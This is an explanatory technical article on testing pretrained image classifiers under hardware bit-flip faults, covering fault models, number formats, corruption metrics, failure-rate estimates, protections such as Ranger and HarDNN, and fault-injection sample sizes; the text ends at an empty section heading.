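# Testing pretrained classifiers under hardware errors, and how the results relate to research on neural-network fault tolerance

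## Pretrained classifiers, hardware errors and how they are tested

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "bird". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, and the hardware that runs them sometimes makes errors. Radiation can flip a bit in memory, a transistor can wear out, or a designer may deliberately use a simpler multiplier whose results are slightly off. Engineers want to know how much error a network can tolerate before its output gets worse. They usually take a pretrained network, run it with errors in the memory or the arithmetic without retraining it, and compare the results with those of a fault-free run.

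A test produces a resilience figure, such as the share of faults that had no effect. This figure depends on the device, but also on which faults the experimenter chose, what counted as an effect and how many trials were run. Much of the argument in the field is about which of these factors a given figure reflects.

### From pixels to a class

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes some input numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, and adds up the products. With inputs 2, 1 and 4 and weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Multiplying one input by its weight and adding the product to the running sum is a multiply-and-accumulate (MAC) operation, and the circuit that performs it is a MAC unit. The network then usually applies an activation function to the sum. The most common one,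 ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result, here still 1, is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer.

In convolutional networks, the standard design for images for many years, each neuron takes its inputs from a small patch of the image or of the previous layer's output, and the same weights are applied to every patch. The last layer is typically a softmax, which converts the final scores into probabilities. The class with the highest probability is the network's prediction, or "top-1" class (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020, *HarDNN*).

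ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, has about 25.6 million parameters (weights and a few similar stored numbers). *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) reports that it correctly classifies 76.13% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Special chips called accelerators do this work quickly. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) describes their common layout, in which main memory feeds a buffer on the chip, and the buffer feeds an array of processing elements, each with a multiplier, an adder and its own small stores. A hardware error can corrupt a bit in any of these places.

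During training, a program shows the network labelled pictures and adjusts its weights over many rounds to reduce its mistakes. The program then saves the weights to a file, and anyone using the network loads them into memory, where they normally stay constant. A network is frozen if its weights get no further training before or during the test.

### Why not retrain?

Retraining can repair a good deal of damage, because the weights adapt to whatever the hardware does to them. A test that rules it out may therefore look needlessly harsh. There are practical reasons for it all the same. Mrazek, Vasicek and colleagues (2019), in *ALWANN*, studied networks on multipliers that save energy by being inexact, and took a trained, frozen network as their starting point. For a proprietary network, they note, the training pictures may not be available to the person fitting it to a chip. Retraining is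 also slow when software has to imitate an unusual circuit at every multiplication: from earlier results they put the time for one 50-layer network at 89 days. (Chips and simulators have become faster since 2019, so the figure is a guide to the problem and not a current price.)

Another reason is that many faults appear after the network is in service. Meta (2025), in *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable*, reports that a device may fail its computational checks only after months of use. The company reports about one silent corruption, in which a chip miscomputes and leaves no trace, per thousand devices, compared with one fault per million for the older problem of bits flipped by radiation. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent errors, and confirmed that some had passed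 their checks at first and begun to fail only after use. An operator in that position has a faulty chip and a network that is already trained, so any resilience must already be present in the network.

### Fault, error, failure

In reliability engineering, "failure", "error" and "fault" have distinct meanings. The standard definitions come from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, internal or visible to users, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

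A wire stuck at 0 inside a multiplier is a fault. As long as the correct signal on that wire is 0, the fault has no effect, and Avižienis and colleagues call it dormant. When the correct signal is 1, the fault becomes active and the multiplier produces a wrong product, which is an error. The classifier fails if the error spreads through the layers and changes the output from "truck" to "bird", but many errors never change the output.

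Whether a change in the output is a failure depends on what the classifier is supposed to provide. A small shift in the probabilities is not a failure if users see only the class name, but it may be one if another program uses the probabilities, for example to decide when to brake.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault, or soft error, corrupts a value once and leaves the hardware intact. The standard example is a particle strike. A permanent fault stays, so the stuck wire corrupts every multiplication that needs a 1 on it. A simulation can distinguish the two by how it picks which positions to corrupt. *MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a software tool for such experiments, represents permanent faults by fixed positions and soft errors by positions drawn at random each time. An approximate circuit has neither kind of fault. It works as designed and gives the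 same slightly wrong result every time it receives the same inputs. Its designer accepted those errors in exchange for lower energy use or a smaller chip.

The damage from hardware errors can also depend enormously on whether they are deliberate. Radiation and wear affect bits regardless of their function, whereas an attacker who can flip bits will look for the ones that do the most harm. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the two cases and studies only random faults. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier result in which random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million parameters reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. They found that most of the 19 networks they examined had at least one parameter in which a single well-chosen flip destroyed over 90% of the accuracy. These results are compatible because the first concerns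 what to expect on average and the second concerns the worst case.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

How much harm a flip can do depends first on how the machine writes numbers down. The usual format during training is 32-bit floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, 8 bits hold the exponent and 23 bits hold the mantissa, which gives the digits. The value is

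(−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127).

The weight 0.5 is 1.0 × 2^−1, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11111110, which is 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. If the lowest mantissa bit flips instead, the weight changes by 2^−24, about 6 × 10^−8.

In the small neuron above, the harmless flip moves the output from 1 to about 1.0000001. After the harmful flip, the neuron multiplies 1.7 × 10^38 by the input 2. The product exceeds the largest number the format can hold, so the sum becomes infinity, which ReLU passes on unchanged. If later layers subtract one infinity from another, the result is NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN.

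Before running the network on a chip, engineers often quantize it, which means storing its numbers in fewer bits, usually as 8-bit integers with a common scale factor. With a scale of 0.01, the integer 50, or 00110010 in binary, stands for 0.5. The top bit of a signed 8-bit integer counts for −128, so flipping it gives 50 − 128 = −78, and the weight becomes −0.78. The neuron's sum is then −1.56 − 1 + 1 = −1.56, which ReLU turns into 0. The output should have been 1, but the next layer may well absorb an error of this size. A single bit flip in this format changes the stored integer by at most 128.

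Experiments agree with the arithmetic. Huang and colleagues injected errors into each bit position of VGG-11, an 11-layer network, in a 16-bit floating-point format. Accuracy was highly sensitive to errors in the high exponent bits, less sensitive to errors in the sign bit, and hardly affected by errors in the mantissa. In a fixed-point format, which works like the scaled integers, sensitivity fell steadily from the highest bit to the lowest.

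The effect of a bit flip also depends on the stored value. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 produces a huge number, while in 2.0 the same bit is already 1, and flipping it produces zero. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) shows this dependence in a small network, ResNet8. For one fixed bit position in one layer, a flip had little visible effect on accuracy for some original values and caused a steep drop for others. A claim such as "the network withstands flips in bit 30" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the values that the network stores.

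### The test, step by step

Fault injection means deliberately putting a fault or its effect into a system and watching the output. The procedure for a frozen classifier is as follows.

1. Run the test images without any fault and record the outputs. This is the "golden" run.
2. Choose a fault model, the rule that says which values to corrupt, how, how often and for how long. "Flip one random bit of one random weight" is a fault model.
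3. Choose a location that fits the rule: a layer, a value within it, a bit.
4. Corrupt that value.
5. Run the same images again.
6. Compare the outputs with the golden run and classify the outcome as masked, silent data corruption, or crash.
7. Restore the original value.
8. Return to step 3 until there are enough trials.

The golden run needs care because two healthy machines can produce results that differ in the last digits if they add numbers in a different order. Ma and colleagues used a compiler that fixes the order of the instructions and checked that all 15 of their healthy machines gave identical results for the same computation. This allowed them to attribute every difference on a suspect machine to its hardware.

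Step 4 depends on the target. An experimenter can corrupt a weight once and run the whole test set, because weights are the same for every picture. Each activation is specific to one picture, so the experimenter must choose a picture and a position together. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes this per-picture approach for faults in a chip's registers, with one golden inference for each image followed by repeated inferences that each contain a fault.

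Most of the assumptions are made in step 2. Studies usually assume that a single bit flips. Bires and colleagues do too, though they acknowledge that real faults may corrupt several bits at once or cluster in time and space. In step 8, nearly every study takes a sample because there are so many possible tests. For example, ResNet-50's 32-bit weights have about 820 million possible single-bit flips, and each could be tried on 50,000 test images.

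Studies define the labels in step 6 differently. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, call a fault masked only if the network's confidence values match those of the golden run. If the confidences change but the predicted class does not, they record a "safe" silent corruption, and if the class changes, a "critical" one. Mahmoud and colleagues call a fault masked whenever the top-1 class stays the same. The same run can therefore count as masked in one study and as silent corruption in the other. Some studies divide silent corruption into finer categories.

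### Where the fault goes in

Experimenters can inject a fault at several depths between the program and the silicon.

- **Software level:** a tool changes weights or activations inside the program that runs the network, with no model of the chip.
- **Instruction level:** a tool rewrites the machine instructions so that a register or arithmetic unit of a real processor appears to deliver a corrupted value.
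- **Circuit level:** a simulator works through a description of the chip's registers and logic, and corrupts one of them.
- **Physical device:** the experimenter disturbs an actual chip, for example with a particle beam or an electromagnetic pulse.

Tests further down the list are generally more faithful to the hardware but more expensive. According to *NPU-Aware Fault Injection and Statistical Sensitivity Analysis for CNN Reliability Evaluation* (2026), radiation tests reflect real behaviour best, but they are costly, slow and hard to reproduce. Circuit simulation is precise but so demanding that it suits only small parts of a chip. Most studies use software injection because it is the quickest, but measurements are needed to establish whether its results carry over to real devices.

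Software-level tests that corrupt only a network's own numbers cannot produce the crashes that wrong memory addresses cause, a limit that is clear even without beam experiments. When Esposito and colleagues flipped bits in weights at the software level, the program never crashed. When they made register bits stick at the instruction level, the share of faults that ended in a crash or hang reached 47.5% in the MobileNet V2 network. Registers hold memory addresses as well as weights and activations, and a program with a wrong address tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access.

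### Why most faults leave no trace

Most injected faults are masked. Li and colleagues collected several studies' estimates of the chance that a transient error changes a network's output. The numerical estimates range from about 0.1% to 1.6%, although the studies used different fault models and number formats. The belief that neural networks are inherently fault-tolerant predates these measurements. Li and colleagues dispute it, pointing out that even a single transient fault can cause a safety violation.

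Much of the masking has simple mechanical causes. If a corrupted weight is multiplied by an input of zero, the product is still zero, and ReLU produces many zeros. If an error makes a negative sum more negative, ReLU still outputs zero. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small window and drop errors in the rest. Rounding removes small differences. Some networks, such as the ResNet family, also have shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, so a correct copy of the input is combined with the layer's damaged output. The top-1 class depends only on which score is highest, so if "truck" leads "bird" by a wide margin, the scores can change considerably without changing the prediction.

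An error can spread widely and still be masked. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit in the first layer of VGG-11 and counted the neurons whose values changed, averaging over 10,000 images. The number grew rapidly from layer to layer, until nearly all neurons in the final layers differed from the fault-free run. Accuracy was 76.49% without the fault, 76.49% after a flip in an activation, and 76.34% after a flip in a weight. The number of changed neurons was therefore a poor indicator of harm, although some predictions may have changed even when accuracy did not.

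### Accuracy drop and mismatch rate

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and a fault then changes 40 of its predictions. Of these, 25 go from right to wrong, 5 from wrong to right, and 10 from one wrong class to another. The mismatch rate is the share of predictions that differ from the fault-free run, regardless of which is correct. Here it is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The accuracy drop is the difference between the two runs in the share of predictions that match the true labels. The faulty classifier gets 900 − 25 + 5 = 880 images right, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, a drop of 2 percentage points.

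In general, if *a* predictions go from right to wrong, *b* from wrong to right and *c* from wrong to wrong among *N* images,

mismatch rate = (*a* + *b* + *c*) / *N*, accuracy drop = (*a* − *b*) / *N*.

The accuracy drop cannot exceed the mismatch rate, and it can be zero even when many predictions change. If the example had 25 repairs instead of 5, accuracy would not drop, but the mismatch rate would be 6%.

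The mismatch rate measures how often the hardware changes the program's output, which is useful for checking that a new chip reproduces an old one. It needs no labels, so it also works on pictures that nobody has classified by hand. Someone deciding whether a worn chip can stay in service probably needs the accuracy drop, which measures how much worse the classifier has become, along with a list of the new mistakes.

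Aggregate measures can hide the effects of hardware faults, as *Silent Blindness* (2026) shows for small hardware classifiers that detect malicious software. On average, 72.3% of the simulated faults in its tree-based detectors changed both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Such faults could still change individual predictions, including the detection of particular families of malware.

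Published figures need converting to common definitions before they can be compared. Hong and colleagues divide the accuracy drop by the original accuracy, so the 2-point drop in the example becomes a relative drop of 2.2%. Mahmoud and colleagues use "mismatch" both for a prediction that differs from the fault-free prediction and for one that differs from the true label. Under the second definition, the example has 120 mismatches, 95 of them on images that the classifier got wrong before the fault.

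Averages over many faults can also mislead. If 99 faults do nothing and one lowers accuracy by 80 points, the mean drop is 0.8 points, which matches none of them. *NPU-Aware Fault Injection and Statistical Sensitivity Analysis for CNN Reliability Evaluation* therefore also records the largest deviation in the output. Mahmoud and colleagues found that changed predictions were too rare to compare parts of a network quickly, so they measured how far each fault shifted the network's loss, the score that training minimizes. For ResNet-50, this took about a tenth of the time to give comparable estimates of which parts were vulnerable.

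Neither basic metric clearly accounts for a run that ends without a prediction. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), which tested a small accelerator by firing electromagnetic pulses at it, handles such runs by reporting three separate rates. The misclassification rate covers only trials in which the device kept working, the device-failure rate covers all trials, and the third counts faults that persisted. If 60 of 100 pulses disabled such a device and 4 of the other 40 led to wrong classes, its misclassification rate would be 10% and its failure rate 60%.

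## Single bit flips in an inference accelerator

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) flipped single bits in a simulated chip while it classified pictures, and counted how often the answer changed. Much of the later work on transient faults builds on this study. They used four pretrained networks with publicly available weights. ConvNet, the smallest, sorts CIFAR-10 pictures into 10 classes and has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, in which each neuron takes its inputs from the whole previous layer. The other three classify ImageNet photographs. AlexNet and CaffeNet, which are closely related, each have five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and NiN has twelve convolutional layers.

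The group had no circuit description of a real accelerator, so they modified a program that runs neural networks and matched each line of its code to the hardware that would carry it out. They injected some faults into the processing elements' latches, which hold numbers between arithmetic steps, and others into buffers. The buffer faults required a particular design, so they chose Eyeriss, a research accelerator with published dimensions, and scaled it from its original 65-nanometre manufacturing process to 16 nanometres. Eyeriss has a shared global buffer, and each processing element has separate small stores for weights, inputs and running sums. The chip uses the number in a latch once but may read a buffered number many times, so a single flip in a buffer can corrupt many sums.

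Every run contained one flipped bit, and each component received 3,000 random faults, enough to keep the sampling error for latches below half a percentage point. The group left out main memory, the host processor and the control logic that schedules the work, so the results cover wrong numbers but not crashes. The probabilities also apply only to faults that reach a value visible to the program, which excludes particle strikes that fade before any latch captures them.

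### Four grades of corruption

A classifier's output is a ranked list of classes with confidence scores, and a bit-by-bit comparison of two such lists would count trivial differences as failures. Li and colleagues therefore defined four kinds of silent data corruption (SDC):

- **SDC-1:** the top class differs from the top class of the fault-free run.
- **SDC-5:** the top class is not among the five highest-ranked classes of the fault-free run.
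- **SDC-10%:** the confidence score of the top class changes by more than 10% of its fault-free value.
- **SDC-20%:** the same, with a threshold of 20%.

Suppose the fault-free run gives "truck" a confidence of 0.60 and ranks "bus" second. If a fault puts "bus" first, the result is an SDC-1 but not an SDC-5. If it puts "bird" first, and the fault-free run ranked "bird" 300th, the result is both an SDC-1 and an SDC-5. If "truck" stays first but its confidence falls to 0.50, a change of about 17%, the result is an SDC-10% but not an SDC-20%.

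For the three ImageNet networks, the four rates were nearly the same, so the choice of rate hardly matters. A fault strong enough to change the top class usually scrambled the ranking, and with 1,000 classes the new winner was likely to come from outside the old top five, with a very different score. The choice matters much more for ConvNet, which has only ten classes. Half of them are always in the top five, so its SDC-5 rate was low, while its two confidence-based rates were high. The group used SDC-1, which is the same as the mismatch rate, for the rest of the study.

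### The number format matters more than the network

In their 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues estimate that a fault has a 1.62% chance of changing NiN's answer with 32-bit floating-point numbers and a 0.28% chance with 16-bit ones. For AlexNet, the figures are 0.38% and 0.32%. As in the VGG-11 experiment, flips in the high exponent bits did almost all the harm, but here even sign flips did almost none. The 16-bit format has 5 exponent bits instead of 8, so flipping the top one turns 0.5 into 32,768, while in the 32-bit format it produces a 39-digit number. The direction of the flip also mattered, because most correct values lie near zero. Changing an exponent bit from 1 to 0 therefore usually moves a number closer to the other values, while changing one from 0 to 1 moves it far away.

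The largest gap was between two fixed-point formats. In the original paper, Li and colleagues report that 7.19% of faults changed AlexNet's answer in one 32-bit format, 240 times the rate in another. The retrospective gives a factor of 260 and describes both formats as floating-point, with 21 and 5 exponent bits. The floating-point description must be a slip, because the original paper and the retrospective's own list of formats both show them as fixed-point, with 21 and 5 bits for the integer part and the rest for the fraction. The original figure of 240 is safer to quote.

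Flipping the highest bit below the sign changes a value by 2^20, about a million, in the format with 21 integer bits, but by only 16 in the format with 5. When the group flipped this bit in CaffeNet, the answer changed in 26.65% of runs with the first format and 0.22% with the second. Both formats are 32 bits wide, and the gap comes entirely from how much range each has beyond the values the network uses.

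The narrower format has 5 integer bits and cannot represent values beyond ±32, but AlexNet's first layer produces values from about −692 to 663 in a fault-free run. Hardware with this format clips values outside its range to the nearest limit. SDC-1 would not measure any accuracy lost to this clipping, because it compares a faulty run with a fault-free run. A designer who picks a format for its low corruption rate still has to check that the fault-free network works.

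### What makes a flip harmful

The size of an error matters more than how far it spreads. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating-point numbers, pooling layers and ReLU removed 84.36% of the faults before they reached the last layer, and only about 5.5% of those that arrived changed the final ranking. Of the corrupted activations that changed the answer, 80% lay outside the range their layer normally produces, compared with 9.67% of the harmless ones.

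The effect of a bit flip also depends on the layer where it occurs. AlexNet and CaffeNet were very resistant to faults in their first two layers, each of which ends in local response normalization. This operation divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations at the same position in neighbouring feature maps (the grids of activations that each filter produces) and with the activation itself, so a huge value increases its own divisor. When faults occurred in the first layer, the distance between the faulty and correct activations dropped sharply after this step, but it stayed roughly level in NiN and ConvNet, which lack the normalization. Fully connected layers were the most vulnerable, because an error there spreads to every neuron at once and few layers remain to reduce it.

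Li and colleagues recommend normalization layers for this reason, but the advice may not apply to newer networks. Most of those use batch normalization, which in a trained network multiplies each value by one fixed number and adds another, so a value that is a million times too large stays about a million times too large.

### From a probability to a failure rate

A car maker needs to know how often a chip will fail, and the probability that a fault does harm is only one part of that. The other parts are how often faults occur and how many bits are exposed to them. Li and colleagues combine the three in the unit FIT, failures per billion hours:

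FIT = sum over components of (raw fault rate × size × SDC probability).

They estimate the raw rate at 20.49 FIT (failures in a billion hours) per megabit, extrapolating from measurements on an older 28-nanometre process. The global buffer of the scaled-up Eyeriss holds 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits, so it should have 20.49 × 6.125 ≈ 125.5 bit flips in a billion hours. When the chip runs ConvNet with 16-bit fixed-point numbers, 69.70% of these flips change the answer, giving a failure rate of 87.5 FIT. When it runs AlexNet with the same memory and radiation, 0.16% do, giving a rate of 0.2 FIT.

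The strictest level of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, allows fewer than 10 FIT of soft errors for the whole chip that runs the network. The accelerator is only part of that chip, so it should get only part of the allowance. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would together have one failure about every 100 days at 10 FIT and about every 11 days at 87.5 FIT, although a single misclassified image would not necessarily cause an accident.

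The published figures for all four kinds of buffer add up to about 157 FIT for ConvNet and between 2.8 and 3.9 FIT for each of the ImageNet networks. The latches add little. In NiN, they account for 0.004 FIT, compared with 3.9 for the weight stores of the processing elements. Li and colleagues conclude that an unprotected accelerator can exceed the standard by orders of magnitude, but in these figures only ConvNet exceeds the whole chip's allowance of 10 FIT, and it is the network least similar to one that would be used in a self-driving car. Each of the other three would take roughly a third of that allowance, which may well be too much, depending on how the designers divide it.

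ConvNet's rate of 69.70% is unexpectedly high. The format has 16 bits, of which one is the sign and five are integer bits. If the faults fell evenly on all the bits and every flip in those six changed the answer, those flips would account for a rate of only 37.5%. Flips in the fractional bits must therefore have often changed the answer too, although the group found them harmless in the latches. This may be partly because ConvNet's activations are small, never above 12 in normal use, so an error of a quarter or a half is not small by comparison. Repeated reads from the buffer would make this worse.

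The published rates for the small stores in the processing elements match the formula only if the sizes listed in kilobytes are really in kilobits. If the kilobytes are correct, AlexNet's weight stores would contribute about 24 FIT instead of the published 3, and AlexNet too would be over the limit.

### Checking the range

Harmful faults tend to produce values outside the normal range, which suggests a test that needs little computation. Li and colleagues ran each network on representative images without faults, recorded the smallest and largest activation in every layer, and widened these limits by 10%. In service, the host processor would check each layer's results in the global buffer and raise an alarm if a value fell outside the limits. In 180,000 fault injections, the test caught 92.5% of the faults that changed the answer. Li and colleagues calculate that it would lower the failure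 rate of Eyeriss from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT with 32-bit floating-point numbers, and from 2.63 to 0.79 FIT with 16-bit ones.

They also report a precision of 90.21%, defined as one minus the ratio of harmless faults that raise an alarm to all injected faults. Precision usually means the share of alarms that are justified, which can be much lower. Suppose 100 of 10,000 faults are harmful. The check would catch 92 or 93 of these and also flag 979 harmless faults, so only about one alarm in twelve would concern a wrong answer. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because each of these alarms follows a real fault, faults are rare, and a needless alarm leads to only one repeated computation.

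The repetition is still a problem in a car that has to process a camera frame every 33 milliseconds. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) introduced Ranger, which brings out-of-range values back into range instead of raising an alarm. Ranger works on a pretrained network without changing its weights. It runs the network on a fifth of the training images, records the largest activation each layer produces, and inserts an operation that reduces anything larger to that maximum.

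Ranger limits the outputs of pooling steps as well as activations, because an error during pooling could otherwise remain large even after the next layer's limit is applied. Suppose that a layer's activations never exceed 10 and those of the next layer never exceed 1,000. A pooling step between them should pass on the value 2, but a fault turns it into 1,026. If Ranger limited only the activations, the next layer would reduce this to 1,000, still 500 times the correct value. Ranger can apply the limit of 10 to the pooling step because the step selects the largest of several values, none of which should exceed 10.

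Chen and colleagues tested six classifiers and two networks that steer a car from camera images. Across the classifiers, the average share of faults that caused a misclassification fell from 14.92% to 0.44%, a 34-fold improvement. For the steering network from the company Comma.ai, the share of faults that turned the wheel too far fell 50-fold, from 24.98% to 0.49%. For Dave, Nvidia's steering network, it fell only from 20.42% to 7.35%, a factor of 2.77. Dave computes the steering angle with an arctangent, and a small deviation in the function's input can produce a large error in the angle. None of the eight networks lost accuracy in fault-free runs, and the extra arithmetic came to about 0.5%.

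Tighter limits catch more errors but also change some correct values. Chen and colleagues tested this on a version of Dave trained to output the steering angle in degrees. Setting the limit at the 99.9th percentile of observed activations reduced the share of harmful faults from 22.54% without protection to 2.9%, but raised the average steering error without any fault from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees. In a small trial where out-of-range values were replaced with zero, VGG16, a 16-layer classifier, misclassified three of five pictures.

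### What a range limit misses

Ranger has no effect on a wrong value that stays within the normal range, and how many harmful faults do so depends on the number format. Chen and colleagues used a 32-bit fixed-point format and then a 16-bit one with 14 integer bits, which leaves plenty of room for values far above the normal range. Li and colleagues had excluded ConvNet and their two formats with 5 integer bits from the test of the range check because errors there seldom stand out. Chen and colleagues expect Ranger to work with 8-bit numbers too, but they did not test it, and an 8-bit integer with a well-chosen scale has little room above its normal range. The 34-fold gain is probably a good estimate for wide formats but optimistic for the narrow formats that many accelerators use.

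The group also left the last layer out of the fault injection, because its values are the class scores themselves and limiting them did not help. They suggested computing this layer twice instead. It holds only 0.0047% of the values in VGG16. The tests assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory and that the control logic never fails.

Chen and colleagues injected thousands of faults but used ten pictures per network, all of which the network classified correctly without faults. Their error bars show how much the result could vary with another draw of faults, but not with another ten pictures. Results can vary a lot between pictures. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, flipped random bits in AlexNet and in an object detector, and found that some pictures were extremely sensitive while others caused almost no loss of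 accuracy. They trained a small additional network to predict which pictures and layers need strong protection, which reduced computation by 42.12% on average compared with protection that ignores the picture.

Ranger limits every value separately, so it still works well when several errors occur at once. With two to five independent flips, it reduced the classifiers' average corruption rate from 47.55% to 0.87%. Real faults can corrupt many more values, however. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the object detector YOLOv3 has a misdetection rate under a neutron beam 8.66 times the rate from single flips.

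### Computing the vulnerable parts twice

Duplication can catch an error of any size, since two copies of a calculation should agree exactly. Duplicating every calculation halves the speed, so Mahmoud and colleagues designed HarDNN to find the feature maps most worth duplicating. They define a feature map's vulnerability as the product of two probabilities: that an error starts there, and that an error there changes the network's answer. They estimate the first as the map's share of all multiply-and-accumulate operations and measure the second by fault injection. If a map accounts for 2% of the operations and 3% of errors in it change the answer, its vulnerability is 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006. Dividing this by the sum of all the maps' vulnerabilities gives the map's relative vulnerability.

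In the networks HarDNN tested, 30% of the feature maps caused 76% of the corrupted outputs on average. HarDNN duplicates the filters that produce the most vulnerable feature maps and compares the two results. For SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, 30% more computation made the network ten times as resilient. Ranger adds far less computation, but it cannot detect wrong values that are plausible, as duplicating a filter can.

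The relative vulnerabilities changed little when Mahmoud and colleagues used other rules for corrupting a neuron. A ranking of parts by vulnerability is therefore likely to be more dependable than an absolute failure probability, at least across the fault models they tried, and a designer needs only the ranking to decide what to duplicate first.

### Later measurements

In the retrospective, Li and colleagues list their results alongside those of later studies. The entries with floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers, all for ImageNet, are as follows.

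| Network | Number format | Where the bit flips | Chance that the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | 32-bit / 16-bit floating point | Latches and memories | 1.62% / 0.28% |
| AlexNet | 32-bit / 16-bit floating point | Latches and memories | 0.38% / 0.32% |
| AlexNet | 8-bit integer | Neuron output | 0.8% |
| ShuffleNet | 8-bit integer | Neuron output | 0.7% |
| SqueezeNet | 8-bit integer | Neuron output | 0.35% |
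| GoogleNet | 8-bit integer | Neuron output | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit integer | Neuron output | 0.25% |
| VGG19 | 8-bit integer | Neuron output | 0.15% |

The 8-bit entries come from *PyTorchFI*, in which Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues present a tool that changes values inside a running network. They flipped one bit in one randomly chosen neuron in each of over 107 million runs.

The two AlexNet figures, 0.38% and 0.8%, do not show that 8-bit integers are riskier, because the experiments also differed in where the bits flipped and which pictures were used. A flip in a latch may corrupt one of the hundreds of products that make up a sum, while a flip in a neuron's output corrupts the finished sum. The PyTorchFI experiments used only pictures that the network classified correctly without a fault, which excludes many of the borderline pictures where a small error could change the classification.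 None of these percentages accounts for the number of exposed bits or the raw fault rate, so a network with a lower percentage could still fail more often on a larger chip.

The retrospective also lists five networks with 32-bit fixed-point numbers, at 0.32% for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, 1.04% for VGG16, 0.1% for a traffic-sign classifier based on VGG11, and roughly 0.1% for Dave and the Comma.ai network. These figures are almost certainly a copying error. Chen and colleagues tested the same five networks in the same format, with flips in the outputs of operations, and found rates without protection of about 15% on average for classifiers and 20% to 25% for steering. The small numbers match the gap, in the experiments behind those entries, between an estimate from random sampling and a count of every possible flip. The full counts gave 9.10% for the part of VGG16 they covered and 18.04% for VGG11.

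The common claim that about 1% of faults or fewer are harmful holds for the floating-point and 8-bit entries, but not for fixed-point formats with a wide range. Li and colleagues found early evidence of this in 2017, when they measured 7.19% for AlexNet.

The retrospective gives no number for an object detector made for driving and describes the probability only as very low. Saxena (2021), who co-wrote the study behind that entry, reported a high rate of silent corruption in unprotected object detectors, and none from transient faults once the chip's own protection was in place. The retrospective's description probably refers to the protected chip.

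## How many faults must be injected

Failure rates like those in the last table come from samples, because testing every possible fault would take too long even for a small network. *SENTRY* (Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long it would take for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer (a network that cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another). ViT-Tiny has 5.5 million weights of 32 bits each, so about 176 million single-bit flips are possible. The group's desktop processor needed ten seconds per flip to classify 1,000 satellite photographs, so trying every flip would have taken about 56 years.

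The researchers injected 16,538 random flips in two days. They counted a run as a failure when the network produced invalid numbers or its accuracy dropped by more than a set tolerance. The failure rate was 2.93%, with a margin of error of 0.34 percentage points at 99% confidence.

### Deriving the sample size

Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, introduced the sample-size calculation that most later studies use. Suppose that *N* faults are possible and a share *p* of them cause a failure. An experimenter picks *n* of them at random, without repeats, and records the share that fail. From one draw to the next, this share varies around *p* with a standard deviation of

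√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*) × √((*N*−*n*)/(*N*−1)).

The first factor is the spread of *n* independent yes-or-no trials. The second, the finite population correction, shrinks as the sample uses up the population and reaches zero when *n* = *N*. If the sample contains at least a handful of failures, the distribution is close to a normal curve. The estimate then lies within *t* standard deviations of *p* with a known probability, which is 95% for *t* = 1.96 and 99% for *t* = 2.576. The margin of error *e* is *t* times the standard deviation. Squaring this and solving for *n* gives

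*n* = *N* / (1 + *e*²(*N*−1) / (*t*²*p*(1−*p*))).

The formula requires a value for *p*, the rate the experiment is meant to measure. The usual choice is 0.5, which maximizes *p*(1−*p*) and so makes the sample large enough for any rate. For ViT-Tiny at 95% confidence, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Assumed rate | Margin of error | Injections | Time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
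| 50% | 1 point | 9,600 | 27 hours |
| 50% | 0.1 points | 955,000 | 111 days |
| 0.3% | 1 point | 115 | 19 minutes |
| 0.3% | 0.03 points | 128,000 | 15 days |

Cutting the margin of error to a tenth of its size takes about a hundred times as many injections. At this scale, the size of the network hardly affects the number needed, and a network a thousand times larger would still need about 9,600 injections for a 1-point margin. Bhaduri and colleagues set *N* to the number of weights instead of the number of bits, which changed their sample size by only about 50 injections.

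### When failures are rare

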